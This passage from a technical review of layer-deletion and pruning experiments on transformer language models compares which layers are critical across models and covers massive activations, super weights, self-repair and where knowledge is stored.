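| Llama-3.1-8B | Shortened LLaMA | 8–12, 25, 26 | 18.6 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRP | 10, 22–27 | 42.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | None | 13.7 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Shortened LLaMA | 2, 15–18, 20, 21 | 21.1 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | LoRP | 3, 11, 20, 29–32 | 27.9 | 56.7 |

In both models, removing mostly deep layers damaged perplexity more and accuracy less. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) similarly reports that removing deep layers better preserves features that particular tasks need, while removing middle layers better preserves general language modeling.

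The layers that are easiest to remove also vary between models. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* found that removing any one of 21 of the 31 layers tested in LLaMA-2-7B raised perplexity by less than 0.5. Layer 12 was the easiest to remove, with a rise of 0.22. In Mistral, the easiest layers were much deeper, from 23 to 27. Deleting layers from the very end was still catastrophic, raising perplexity to 62 in Mistral and 2,467 in a Qwen model. Layers three quarters of the way through a model can therefore be redundant even when the final ones are not.

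The LoRP researchers attribute part of the variation to model family. They compared the vectors entering every pair of layers and found that similarity fell faster with the distance between layers in Llama, OLMo and Mistral models than in Qwen models. Their scores imply an average cosine similarity between layers of about 0.45 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.62 in Qwen3-8B. They therefore describe redundancy as spread across the depth of the Qwen models but concentrated in particular regions of the other models.

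This claim is about similarity, which does not reliably predict how much removing a layer harms the model, but their pruning results give it some support. Removing seven layers spread across Qwen3-8B gave a perplexity of 27.9, while removing the seven that ShortGPT chose gave 262.7. The gap was much smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, at 42.0 for spread deletions and 67.2 for ShortGPT.

### Peaks in the middle

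Deleting any one of a model's middle layers often does about the same amount of damage, but deleting several together can do more damage than the sum of deleting each alone. Deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 of GPT-2 Medium one at a time raised perplexity by amounts that sum to 17.0%. When Garcia deleted all three together, perplexity rose by 22.3%.

Some models also have a single middle layer that they can't do without, such as layer 16 of OLMo in the tests by Hinostroza and colleagues. Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, reports a more extreme case in SmolLM2-135M, a model with 30 layers and 135 million weights. Wietrzykowski did not delete the layers, but replaced the weights of each with the average of its two neighbors:

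W(l) = (W(l−1) + W(l+1)) / 2

The full model had a perplexity of 22.6. Replacing layer 11 raised it by 63,419%, layer 10 by 9,871%, layer 8 by 2,396% and layer 9 by 378%. Layer 1 was also critical, with a rise of 2,737%. A few layers near the end raised perplexity by 115% to 212% when replaced, and most of the others raised it by less than 30%.

Judging by the formula, the test probably left the first and last layers unchanged, because layer 0 has no layer before it and layer 29 has none after it. That would explain why both show a rise of exactly 0.0%, which would otherwise make them the most dispensable layers after layer 17.

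Wietrzykowski's other experiments support this explanation. Adding random noise to the weights of layer 29 raised perplexity to 1,289, and doing the same to layer 0 raised it to 38.6. Setting the weights of nine supposedly redundant layers to zero, apparently including layers 0 and 29, raised perplexity to 15.5 million. So the zeros in the map are not evidence against the U shape.

The averaging also makes the middle peak hard to interpret. The weights of neighboring layers aren't aligned, so their average can add a harmful vector to the stream instead of removing the layer's contribution. Garcia found that averaging two layers of GPT-2 Medium did far more damage than copying one over the other. Wietrzykowski's noise test gives independent evidence that layer 11 is critical. Noise there raised perplexity to 4,323, and it was still 176 after 200 steps of retraining. But noise in layers 8 and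 10 raised perplexity only to about 58, close to the 55 for layer 1. So the evidence is stronger for one critical middle layer than for the four-layer "critical core" Wietrzykowski describes.

Wietrzykowski also labels layers 14 and 17 "anti-layers" that make the model worse. Averaging raised perplexity by 5.0% for layer 14 and lowered it by 0.6% for layer 17, although noise in either layer lowered it to about 19. All these measurements come from ten English sentences, too few to establish that a layer is harmful.

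Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence for middle peaks in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*. They skipped each layer in turn in six models with 7 to 14 billion weights and recorded how often the most likely next token stayed the same. They used tens of thousands of artificial sentences of four clauses, joined either by "and" or by "that". Clauses joined by "that" are nested, as in "Emily is complaining that Casey is mumbling that the manager is writing".

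Skipping certain middle layers clearly reduced agreement in Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Mistral. These layers were in the region where the model's vectors had their highest intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the vectors vary. In Qwen, the drop came just after this region and only for nested sentences. In Gemma, it came late in the region and was larger for sentences joined by "and". In all six models, skipping a layer tended to change the prediction more often for nested sentences.

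The dips disappeared when Baroni and colleagues tested relative clauses in different positions and compared ambiguous with unambiguous sentences. They found strong effects only at the first and last layers. For the sentences with four clauses, KL divergence and agreement gave similar results, so the choice between these two measures doesn't explain the dips. A test on general text could miss a layer where removal causes a dip, because few of its sentences would depend on that layer.

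### Hybrid models

Hybrid models combine ordinary attention with methods that move information between tokens using less computation. One of these is a state-space part, which processes the text in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested the hybrid model Falcon-H1-0.5B in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*. Each of the model's 36 layers runs an attention part and a state-space part side by side and adds both outputs to the stream. The researchers switched off either all the attention parts or all the state-space parts in the first, middle or last third of the model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

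| Parts switched off | MMLU | Harder ARC science questions | School math problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 73.6 | 40 |
| State-space, first third | 25.5 | 29.4 | 2 |
| State-space, middle third | 45.4 | 59.2 | 28 |
| State-space, last third | 53.8 | 67.6 | 16 |
| Attention, first third | 27.8 | 24.4 | 4 |
| Attention, middle third | 44.1 | 55.5 | 0 |
| Attention, last third | 55.3 | 65.9 | 26 |

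With its early state-space parts switched off, the model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU's four-choice questions. Switching off the late ones lowered its score by only 3 points. The ranking was different on school math, where switching off the late state-space parts did more harm than switching off the middle ones. The model solved no math problems without its middle attention parts. Each math score after a removal comes from only 50 problems, so one problem is worth 2 points, but a fall from 40% to zero is too large to be due to chance.

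Borobia and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 24 layers. Six use ordinary attention and 18 use linear attention, which needs less computation. Deleting layer 15, one of the six, caused the largest average drop on MMLU and the ARC questions, followed by layer 0. This is another case of a critical middle layer.

When Borobia and colleagues deleted six random layers from the hybrid, the result depended almost entirely on whether layer 0 was among them. Perplexity rose from 7.6 to 204,370 in the one trial that deleted layer 0, and averaged 350 in the other four. Random deletion did 119 times more relative damage to Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary transformer with 24 layers, and they suggest that the hybrid may be more tolerant. But a single trial can determine the average, so the gap may partly reflect how many trials happened to delete a critical early layer.

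### Experts in a mixture-of-experts model

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested OLMoE, which has 16 layers with 64 experts each. For each token, a small network called a router picks eight experts and gives each a weight, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of their results. Engmann and colleagues removed up to seven of the eight active experts, starting with the highest-weighted, and measured the rise in loss at 500 token positions in WikiText-2.

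Removing seven experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats in each of the five layers tested between layers 0 and 9, and by 0.431 nats in the last layer. Perplexity therefore rose by at most 9% in the earlier layers and by 54% in the last one.

Most of the damage fell on a small share of positions. Even in the last layer, the loss rose by less than 0.02 nats at at least half the positions. But at the worst 5% of positions in that layer, it rose by at least 2.633 nats, which cut the probability of the correct token to about a fourteenth of its former value or less. In every other layer, the 95th percentile of the rise was at most 0.709 nats.

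OLMoE's first layer was not especially sensitive to the removal of experts, unlike the first layers in the whole-layer tests, but the model may still need that layer. The test left the layer's attention part and one expert running. It apparently removed experts only at the position where it measured the loss, so later layers could still use the undamaged vectors of all earlier tokens.

The peak in the last layer may also be specific to OLMoE. In a related test on OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Engmann and colleagues compared removing the active expert with the highest router weight to removing the one with the lowest. Only OLMoE's last layer gave a statistically reliable difference. They did not repeat the removal of seven experts on the other two models, so the comparison between models is indirect.

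### What recurs and what varies

The most consistent finding is that deleting the first layer severely damages the model. This happens in conventional transformers with half a billion to 72 billion weights, in both normalization designs, and in a hybrid. The severe damage can disappear when researchers remove only part of the layer, as in Gao and colleagues' accuracy tests and in OLMoE. Most of the conventional models are also sensitive to losing their last layers, though less than to losing the first. In Falcon-H1, the last third of the layers was the least important for MMLU.

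The low point of the curve is much less stable. It often lies in the first half or the middle of the model when measured by perplexity, and tends to lie deeper when measured by multiple-choice accuracy, but it also depends on the model, as Mistral's deep low point shows. Several architectures have critical middle layers, but at different depths and often only for certain tasks or sentences.

The effect of size is hard to isolate, because few researchers have run the same test on models that differ mainly in size. Gao and colleagues came closest by comparing two LLaMA-2 models. When they zeroed 80% of the weights in a single layer, the most damage they could do was twice as great in the 7-billion-weight model as in the 13-billion-weight one (1.34 against 0.66). They conclude that damage varies more from layer to layer in smaller models. But when they removed whole structures, the worst damage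 was greater in the larger model, so a bigger model isn't necessarily safer to prune.

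## Why early and late layers matter most

Researchers have proposed separate causes for the sensitivity of the first layers, the tolerance of the middle layers and the sensitivity of the last layers. They have tested some by changing a model and measuring the result. Others fit the sensitivity maps but lack a direct test.

### Deleting and swapping layers in 16 models

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested 16 open models with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They deleted each layer in turn and, separately, swapped each pair of neighboring layers, as in Garcia's interchange test. They ran each altered model on a million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, and measured the KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's.

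Without fine-tuning, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of their top-1 prediction accuracy. That range must exclude the first and last layers, because altering either was catastrophic. The same pattern appeared on HellaSwag, the easier ARC questions and LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage.

Lad and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing the stack into four stages.

| Stage | Proposed work | Evidence |
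|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines each token with nearby ones, so that word pieces become words | Attention patterns, and the harm from removing the first layer |
| Feature engineering | Builds up features of the task and of the things the text mentions | A classifier reading the residual stream distinguishes word senses best around the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Adds up many small votes for plausible next tokens | Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common |
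| Residual sharpening | Lowers the scores of unlikely tokens and removes features no longer needed | Neurons that lower scores become common, and MLP outputs are largest |

The proposed stages are a hypothesis. Their boundaries are approximate, one layer can take part in several stages, and tokens may take different paths. Deleting layers shows that models are sensitive to losing the early and late ones, but most of the evidence for what each stage does is descriptive. For example, counting score-lowering neurons near the end doesn't show that a model fails without its last layer because it has lost those neurons.

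### The first layer as an extension of the embedding

A row of the embedding matrix describes a token without its context. A tokenizer might cut "unpruned" into "un", "pr" and "uned", and the row for "uned" would be the same whichever word it came from. To represent the whole word, a model has to move information from the earlier pieces to the last one, which only attention can do.

If the first layer does much of this work, it acts as an extension of the embedding matrix. Deleting that layer would then give the later layers raw token vectors, which they never received in training. This would explain why deleting it does so much more damage than deleting one of the layers just after it.

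The deletion test alone can't confirm this, because removing any essential part would have the same result. In the GPT-2 Small experiments in *Beyond Importance*, the first layer's MLP stayed the most important part even under mean ablation, so the later layers need something from it that is specific to the text. An MLP processes each token separately, so it can enrich a token's vector or work on what attention has just brought in, but it can't join word pieces by itself. These results therefore support the idea of an extended embedding more than detokenization.

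In Gao and colleagues' tests, removing only a share of the first layer's weights hardly affected LLaMA-2's accuracy, which limits the claim further. A sharper test would replace the first layer with a fixed table of its typical output for each token. If the model still worked, the layer would literally be an extended embedding; otherwise, its use of context would be essential.

### How an early error spreads

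An error in an early layer also passes through more layers than an error in a late one. The residual update shows how. Let δ(l) be the difference between the altered and the full model's stream as it enters layer l. Deleting layer k creates the first difference, δ(k+1) = −f(x(k)). Each later layer then passes the difference on and adds to it:

δ(l+1) = δ(l) + [f(x(l) + δ(l)) − f(x(l))]

The bracket is the change in what layer l adds because its input changed. When δ is small, the bracket is roughly J(l) × δ(l), where J(l) is the matrix of slopes of the layer's output with respect to its input. Applying this repeatedly gives

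δ(L) ≈ (1 + J(L−1)) × … × (1 + J(k+1)) × δ(k+1)

In a model with 32 layers, the error from deleting layer 0 passes through 31 later layers, the error from deleting layer 15 passes through 16, and the error from deleting the last layer passes through none. If each later layer lengthened the error by 3%, an error from layer 0 would grow 2.5-fold and one from layer 15 would grow 1.6-fold. If each later layer shortened it by 3%, the error from layer 0 would shrink to 39% of its original length. Early errors are therefore more dangerous only if later layers amplify them overall.

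The best evidence that early layers act through later ones comes from *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023). They studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion weights from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport a person played. They replaced the output of one attention part or MLP with its output on a different prompt, then compared the total effect on the score of the model's top token with the direct effect, which counts only what the part itself adds to that score. Early parts had large total effects and almost no direct effect, while very late parts had only direct effects.

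But the maps don't show the gradual decline in sensitivity with depth that a growing error would cause. In Chen and Wei's deletions, damage dropped sharply after the first layer and then rose. McGrath and colleagues also found that removing an attention part left the direct effects of most later attention parts almost unchanged, although later parts could still have been using its output in ways the measure misses. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in models trained with 12 to 32 layers, the slopes stay bounded as depth increases, so errors need not explode.

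The size of the initial error may matter more than the number of layers it crosses. Each part normalizes its input, so it responds mainly to the direction of the stream. In the earlier example of equal contributions at right angles, deleting layer 0 would turn the next layer's input by 45 degrees, and deleting layer 15 would turn it by 14 degrees. This estimate also fits the maps only loosely, because it predicts a smooth decline from layer 0 onward.

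### Massive activations and super weights

Early layers are sensitive partly because they produce a few very large activations. In LLaMA-2-7B, a typical entry of the residual stream has a size of about 0.2, but up to four entries have sizes between roughly 480 and 2,600. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found these massive activations in the same two dimensions of the vector for every text, and only at the first token and the first period or line break. They appear abruptly after layer 1 (layer 2 in the paper, which counts from 1) and stay nearly constant until the last few layers.

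Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced the largest of these values to single weights in the MLP's narrowing matrix. Although the two papers used different methods, both identify position 2,533 of the stream and the same layer in LLaMA-2-7B, and position 4,743 and layer 3 in LLaMA-2-13B.

The table shows the results when each group changed these numbers. Perplexity is measured on WikiText, and accuracy is averaged over seven benchmarks for the original LLaMA-7B and five for LLaMA-2-7B.

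| Model | Change | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 5.67 | 70.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | One super weight set to zero | 1,211 | 35.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7,000 other very large weights set to zero | 6.08 | 69.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | Super weight set to zero, its large activation restored | 721 | 50.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | None | 5.47 | 69.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Massive activations set to zero | Infinite | 36.8 |
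| LLaMA-2-7B | Massive activations set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.9 |

With its massive activations set to zero, LLaMA-2-7B did no better than guessing, which would average 40% on the five benchmarks used. Setting the same activations to their averages did no harm. They therefore act as constants that later layers depend on but that carry no information about the text. A layer can seem critical in a zeroing test only because it supplies such a constant.

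Once these constant, massive activations appear, most of the attention in later layers goes to the few tokens that hold them. When Sun and colleagues trained a model with extra learned key and value vectors in its attention layers, it developed no massive activations. This suggests that ordinary models create them because attention needs a fixed value to draw on.

Removing the super weight also changes what the model predicts. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", LLaMA-7B gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. On average over 500 prompts, removing the weight roughly doubled the probability of "the" and raised that of a comma about tenfold.

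LLaMA's MLP can produce such large values because it multiplies two vectors that come from the same input, so one very large input entry can enter the product squared. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a single input channel of one MLP, fixed for each model, controls whether the massive activations appear. When that channel's value passes a threshold, the MLP's output approaches a quadratic expression that combines a few columns of the narrowing matrix, and those columns already have the shape of the massive activations. *House of Cards* (2024) also traces the massive activations to the hidden neurons of an early MLP.

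When a removal test deletes only a share of a layer's units, the layer's measured sensitivity can therefore depend on which units the proxy selects. In LLaMA-7B, the super weight connects hidden neuron 7,003 of layer 2 to the residual stream. Removing thousands of the layer's 11,008 neurons would wreck the model if this neuron were among them, but might do little otherwise. Ma and colleagues' rule of leaving the first three layers unpruned happens to protect this neuron.

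Restoring the large activation recovered only part of the loss, so the super weight must also act in other ways. The recovery was probably smaller than it appears in the table. With the activation restored, two of the seven benchmark scores, for HellaSwag and WinoGrande, match the full model's to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error. The other five benchmarks recovered about 31% of the lost accuracy, compared with 43% over all seven.

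Other groups have confirmed the collapse, but not that it happens in every model. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set the super weights that Yu and colleagues had identified to zero in five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all of them. In OLMo-7B it went from 9.59 to 42,024, while accuracy on the easier ARC questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Removing the largest weights in five other models had no measurable effect, so size alone doesn't identify a super weight. Those models may still have super weights, because Subramanian and colleagues did not search them for the activation spikes that reveal one.

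Super weights explain less about the shape of the maps than their effect suggests. Yu and colleagues write that super weights always lie in an early layer, but their own list includes layer 10 of LLaMA-30B and layer 24 of OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers. Subramanian and colleagues found nine weight positions, spread over layers 1 to 12 of OLMo-1B's 16 layers, that produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 texts they tried. None of the listed weights is in layer 0, whose deletion does the most damage. Super weights could make layers 1 to 3 essential in some models and help explain why deleting layers 1 and 2 of Qwen3-8B did so much damage in Garcia's tests, but Garcia did not check this.

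Mixture-of-experts models may have a similar weak spot. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small set of experts is crucial to open models of this type. A removal test on Gemma-3 could also fail for reasons unrelated to the missing part if it is run at 16-bit precision. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that the model's massive activations can exceed the range of 16-bit numbers and produce infinite values.

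### Why the middle layers tolerate changes

Exchanging two layers measures how much each depends on the other. If A(x) and B(x) are the vectors that two neighboring layers add, the two possible orders give

A first: x + A(x) + B(x + A(x))

B first: x + B(x) + A(x + B(x))

and the difference between them is

[B(x + A(x)) − B(x)] − [A(x + B(x)) − A(x)]

Each bracket is the change in one layer's contribution when the other runs first. If both brackets are small, the order hardly matters, and deleting layer A removes little beyond A's own contribution. The swaps by Lad and colleagues did little damage in the middle of the stack, so middle layers nearly commute. The two brackets could also cancel and make the difference small, but this is unlikely in most pairs across 16 models.

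Lad and colleagues also examined what the swapped layers wrote to the residual stream in Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL. A layer moved to a neighboring position generally kept writing a similar vector. In the earlier part of the stack, an MLP moved one position forward produced output especially close to that of the MLP it displaced, which suggests that neighbors refine the same features step by step. From about halfway, the outputs of neighboring MLPs were nearly at right angles, which suggests more specialized work. Duplicate work can therefore explain the tolerance of the earlier middle layers better than that of the later ones.

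*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) gives another reason to expect models to tolerate losing a layer. It finds that the loss of language models falls in proportion to 1 over the number of layers, probably because layers with similar functions average out each other's errors. If that holds, going from 32 layers to 31 would raise the part of the loss that depends on depth by about 3%. However, this result comes from comparing models trained at different depths, and a model that loses a layer after training hasn't had the chance to adapt. Averaging also can't explain why some individual middle layers, such as layer 16 of OLMo, are critical.

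### Self-repair

When a part is removed, later parts can change their output and make up for some of the loss. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. It causes removal tests to understate how much the part does in the intact model.

McGrath and colleagues found that when one part of a model is removed, later parts can compensate for it. In most layers, the total effect of removing a part on the top token's score was smaller than the part's direct effect, even though removal may also disrupt later parts. When they disabled the attention part of layer 18 on one prompt, the attention part of layer 20 added much more to the top token's score than it did in the intact model. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

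Late MLPs also helped compensate. In the intact model they tend to lower the score of the most likely token, but they lower it less when an attention part that promoted the token is removed. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The relationship was strongest at layer 23, where the compensating response explained 92% of the variance in how later parts changed.

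Repair by later layers can distort a ranking of a model's parts. Suppose part A adds 2.0 to the score of the correct token and later layers restore 70% of the loss when A is removed, while part B adds 0.8 and nothing makes up for its loss. Removing A lowers the score by 0.6 and removing B lowers it by 0.8, so B ranks higher even though A contributes more.

| Part | Contribution in the intact model | Restored by later layers | Loss in the removal test |
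|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The removal test ranks B above A, although A does two and a half times as much. The ranking is still right for someone who wants to delete only one part, because the deployed model will also repair itself. It is wrong for someone who also deletes the layers that do the repairing. If the 1.4 of repair comes from a layer that adds nothing extra while A is present, deleting one layer at a time could make that layer look dispensable too, but deleting both would cause a drop of 2.0. Garcia found that deleting three layers together did more harm than the sum of the separate deletions. Self-repair may be one reason, but no experiment has yet linked the two.

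Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary text instead of factual prompts, and in single attention heads instead of whole attention layers. In one experiment on a million tokens of the Pile, they replaced the output of each head of Pythia-1B with its output on unrelated text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

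Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, in which later parts of the model make up for a head's removal. This happened in models of several sizes and families, but the repair was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. For the same head, later parts might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the removal had taken away on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. An average over many tokens therefore poorly predicts the effect on any particular one.

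Some of the repair, possibly 30%, comes from the normalization step before the unembedding matrix. This step divides the final vector by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the divisor falls to a smaller S′, and everything left in the vector counts for more:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

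Suppose the correct token's score is 15, the removed head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so rescaling alone offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda measured S/S′ for one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where that head mattered most. It was above 1 on 90.7% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with output from other text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. The removal method therefore affects how much repair a test includes.

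The cause of self-repair is unknown. Earlier researchers suspected dropout, a training method that randomly disables units, but the model that McGrath and colleagues tested was trained without it. They conjecture that training occasionally breaks parts of a network by accident and so favors networks that still work when parts fail.

These experiments removed attention parts, MLPs or heads, and usually replaced the missing part's output with other output. Repair may not be equally strong when a whole layer is removed. Repair in these experiments was most predictable in the middle and later layers, not the earliest ones, which matches the maps.

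### Normalization and the use of depth

The growth of the residual stream tends to lower cosine scores with depth, and it also reduces the weight of each later layer's contribution. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) estimates that growth. If each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the sum after L layers is L, so its length is about √L. To overwrite the stream, a layer would have to write a vector of that length, which is about 5.7 after 32 layers and 8.9 after 80.

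Researchers call the weak contribution of deep layers "the curse of depth", after a 2025 paper by Sun and colleagues. According to *IMU-1* (2026), that paper attributes the problem to accumulated effects of normalization that suppress later layers. The 2025 paper's remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies each normalized input by 1/√l, where l is the layer number, starting from 1.

Training experiments support the diagnosis. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* varied only the number of layers, from 12 to 32, and found that layers in the deeper models were less useful, were easier to exchange, and had lower causal scores. The causal score, which Csordás and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how much each layer influences the computations of all later layers.

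The remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, has done less well. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested it in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights. The models reached their predictions earlier in the stack, which is the opposite of the intended effect. Models that gained layers during training made more use of their later layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained models with up to 512 layers. Those with conventional normalization stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, while those with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96.

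A rough calculation suggests why the remedy may backfire. If a layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, layer 32 writes a vector of length 0.18 instead of 1. The stream also grows more slowly, reaching a length of 2.0 instead of 5.7, but the layer's share of it still falls from 18% to 9%. Training can enlarge the weights to compensate, so the calculation shows only that the formula doesn't guarantee a larger role for deep layers.

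These experiments are good evidence that extra depth goes partly unused. But because they all change how a model is trained, they don't directly test whether normalization makes the middle layers of an existing model matter less. Chen and Wei compared two normalization designs and found the same broad pattern in both, which suggests that normalization is at most part of the explanation.

### The last layers

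The last layers are harder to remove than the deep layers just before them, partly because they write larger vectors. Lad and colleagues found that the length of the MLP's output rose toward the end of the network and peaked in the final layers in all 16 models they tested. This increase offsets the growth of the residual stream.

Late layers also matter because of their position. Layers further on can correct an earlier layer's contribution, but after the last layer only normalization remains before the unembedding matrix. Normalization can rescale the whole vector but can't replace missing content. Rushing and Nanda still measured some self-repair for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. The attention part and MLP run side by side there, so no later part could have responded, and the repair must come from the rescaling.

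Lad and colleagues repeated layers, instead of removing them, to test whether late layers sharpen the prediction. They ran each of five consecutive layers twice in a row (5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and so on). Repeating layers in the second half of the model made the predicted distribution more concentrated than the original model's, and repeating layers at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. The results of this intervention fit the proposed sharpening stage, but they don't show what the model loses without the original layers.

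McGrath and colleagues found the opposite effect, in which late MLPs lower the score of the most likely token and make the prediction less concentrated. Both effects can occur in one model, with some neurons suppressing unlikely tokens and others reducing overconfidence in the top token. One group used ordinary text and the other used factual prompts, so neither result shows which effect is stronger in general.

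Sharpening would help to explain why perplexity and accuracy disagree about which layers matter most. Suppose the layers before the last give three tokens scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the last layer doubles them to 4, 2 and 0. The probability of the first token rises from 0.67 to 0.87, and if that token is correct, its loss falls from 0.41 to 0.14. The tokens stay in the same order, so a multiple-choice score would not change. This fits Falcon-H1, where switching off parts in the last third of the layers barely affected MMLU. It doesn't fit the results of Lad and colleagues, who found that removing the last layer also ruined performance on multiple-choice benchmarks, so the last layer in those models must do more than make the prediction more confident.

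## Whether a sensitive layer is where knowledge is stored

A layer can be essential without storing any facts. It may move a fact to where the model needs it, or supply a kind of input that later layers can't work without. So the layers LLaMA can't do without may not be the ones that hold its knowledge, though the name Chen and colleagues gave their removal test, "knowledge distribution analysis", suggests they are.

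### Three abilities that removal can damage

Deleting a layer can damage a model's general next-token prediction, recall of facts and multi-step reasoning, and may damage one far more than the others. Researchers test each ability differently.

| Ability | Common tests | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Loss or perplexity on Wikipedia or web text | Predict how ordinary prose continues |
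| Recall of facts | TriviaQA, much of MMLU | Answer a trivia or exam question |
| Multi-step reasoning | GSM8K, MATH500 | Solve a math problem by writing out the steps |

GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems. In one, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner uses 7 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to calculate that 9 eggs are left and then that they sell for $18, so a mistake in the first step makes the final answer wrong.

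The benchmarks don't cleanly separate knowledge from other abilities. MMLU includes math as well as factual questions. BoolQ supplies a passage that contains the answer, so a model can do well by reading instead of remembering. Gromov and colleagues treat HellaSwag as a test of reasoning, while *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a test of commonsense knowledge.

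### Removing the most similar block

Gromov and colleagues reason that if a model answers questions just as well without a layer, the layer's weights aren't necessary for storing the knowledge used to answer them. They tested seven open models with 32 to 80 layers: Mistral-7B, Phi-2 and several from the Llama-2 and Qwen families.

They chose layers by angular distance, which compares the residual stream entering layer l with the stream entering layer l+n:

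d(l, n) = (1/π) × arccos( [x(l) · x(l+n)] / [‖x(l)‖ × ‖x(l+n)‖] )

The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 0.14 for vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9, and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. The comparison uses only the last token of each text, because only that token's vector depends on the whole text.

To remove n layers, they computed the distance for every possible starting layer and chose the layer with the smallest. They deleted the n consecutive layers starting there and passed the stream from before the gap straight to the layer after it. Finally, they trained the model briefly on web text to repair the damage.

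The smallest distances were usually between deep layers, but blocks that included the last layer had some of the largest. The method therefore tends to delete deep layers and keep the last one. The Qwen models were an exception, because some of their shallow layers were also very similar.

Accuracy on MMLU stayed almost flat as layers were removed, up to a threshold, then dropped sharply to the 25% expected from guessing. The threshold was about 45% to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 family, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. The loss of Llama-2-70B after healing rose smoothly through the range where its accuracy collapsed.

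Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the deepest layers, except the last, without measuring any distances. Without healing, accuracy quickly fell toward the level of random guessing. After healing, this rule did almost as well as choosing layers by distance.

Testing the model before healing would have suggested that the deleted deep layers held the knowledge, but a short training run on general web text restored the accuracy. That run is unlikely to have retaught the answers to thousands of exam questions, so most of the knowledge must have survived in the remaining layers, and the deletion had mainly damaged the model's ability to use it.

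### Do shallow layers store and deep layers compute?

Gromov and colleagues could remove deep layers without lowering MMLU scores, but the loss still rose. They considered whether deep layers might do complicated computations such as reasoning, or might matter when a model has to write many tokens before it answers.

To decide between these, they tested the pruned Llama-2-70B on three more tasks. Accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell as soon as they removed any layers. Accuracy stayed flat at first on a version of MMLU in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, as it had on ordinary MMLU. They concluded that long answers alone didn't explain the drops. They tentatively suggest that shallow layers store and retrieve knowledge, while deep layers matter more for higher-level computation.

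The evidence that shallow layers hold the facts is indirect. The experiments mostly removed deep layers, so they show only that models don't need many of those layers for MMLU. The facts could also lie in the middle layers or be spread across several places, and Gromov and colleagues list where models store knowledge as an open question.

The test of long answers is also weak evidence about tasks that require written reasoning, because writing out the reasoning didn't help even the full model. It scored about 43% on MMLU that way, against about 69% when it answered directly.

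Choosing layers by similarity score explains part of the early drop on reasoning tasks. When Hinostroza and colleagues chose which layers of LLaMA-3-8B to remove by accuracy instead, HellaSwag scores held up much longer, and GSM8K scores hardly fell after they removed two layers. Their rerun used a smaller model and removed layers one at a time instead of as a block, so it doesn't repeat the original experiment exactly. But it shows that some layers can be removed with little effect on reasoning, and that choosing by similarity misses them.

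### Recall and arithmetic with one layer missing

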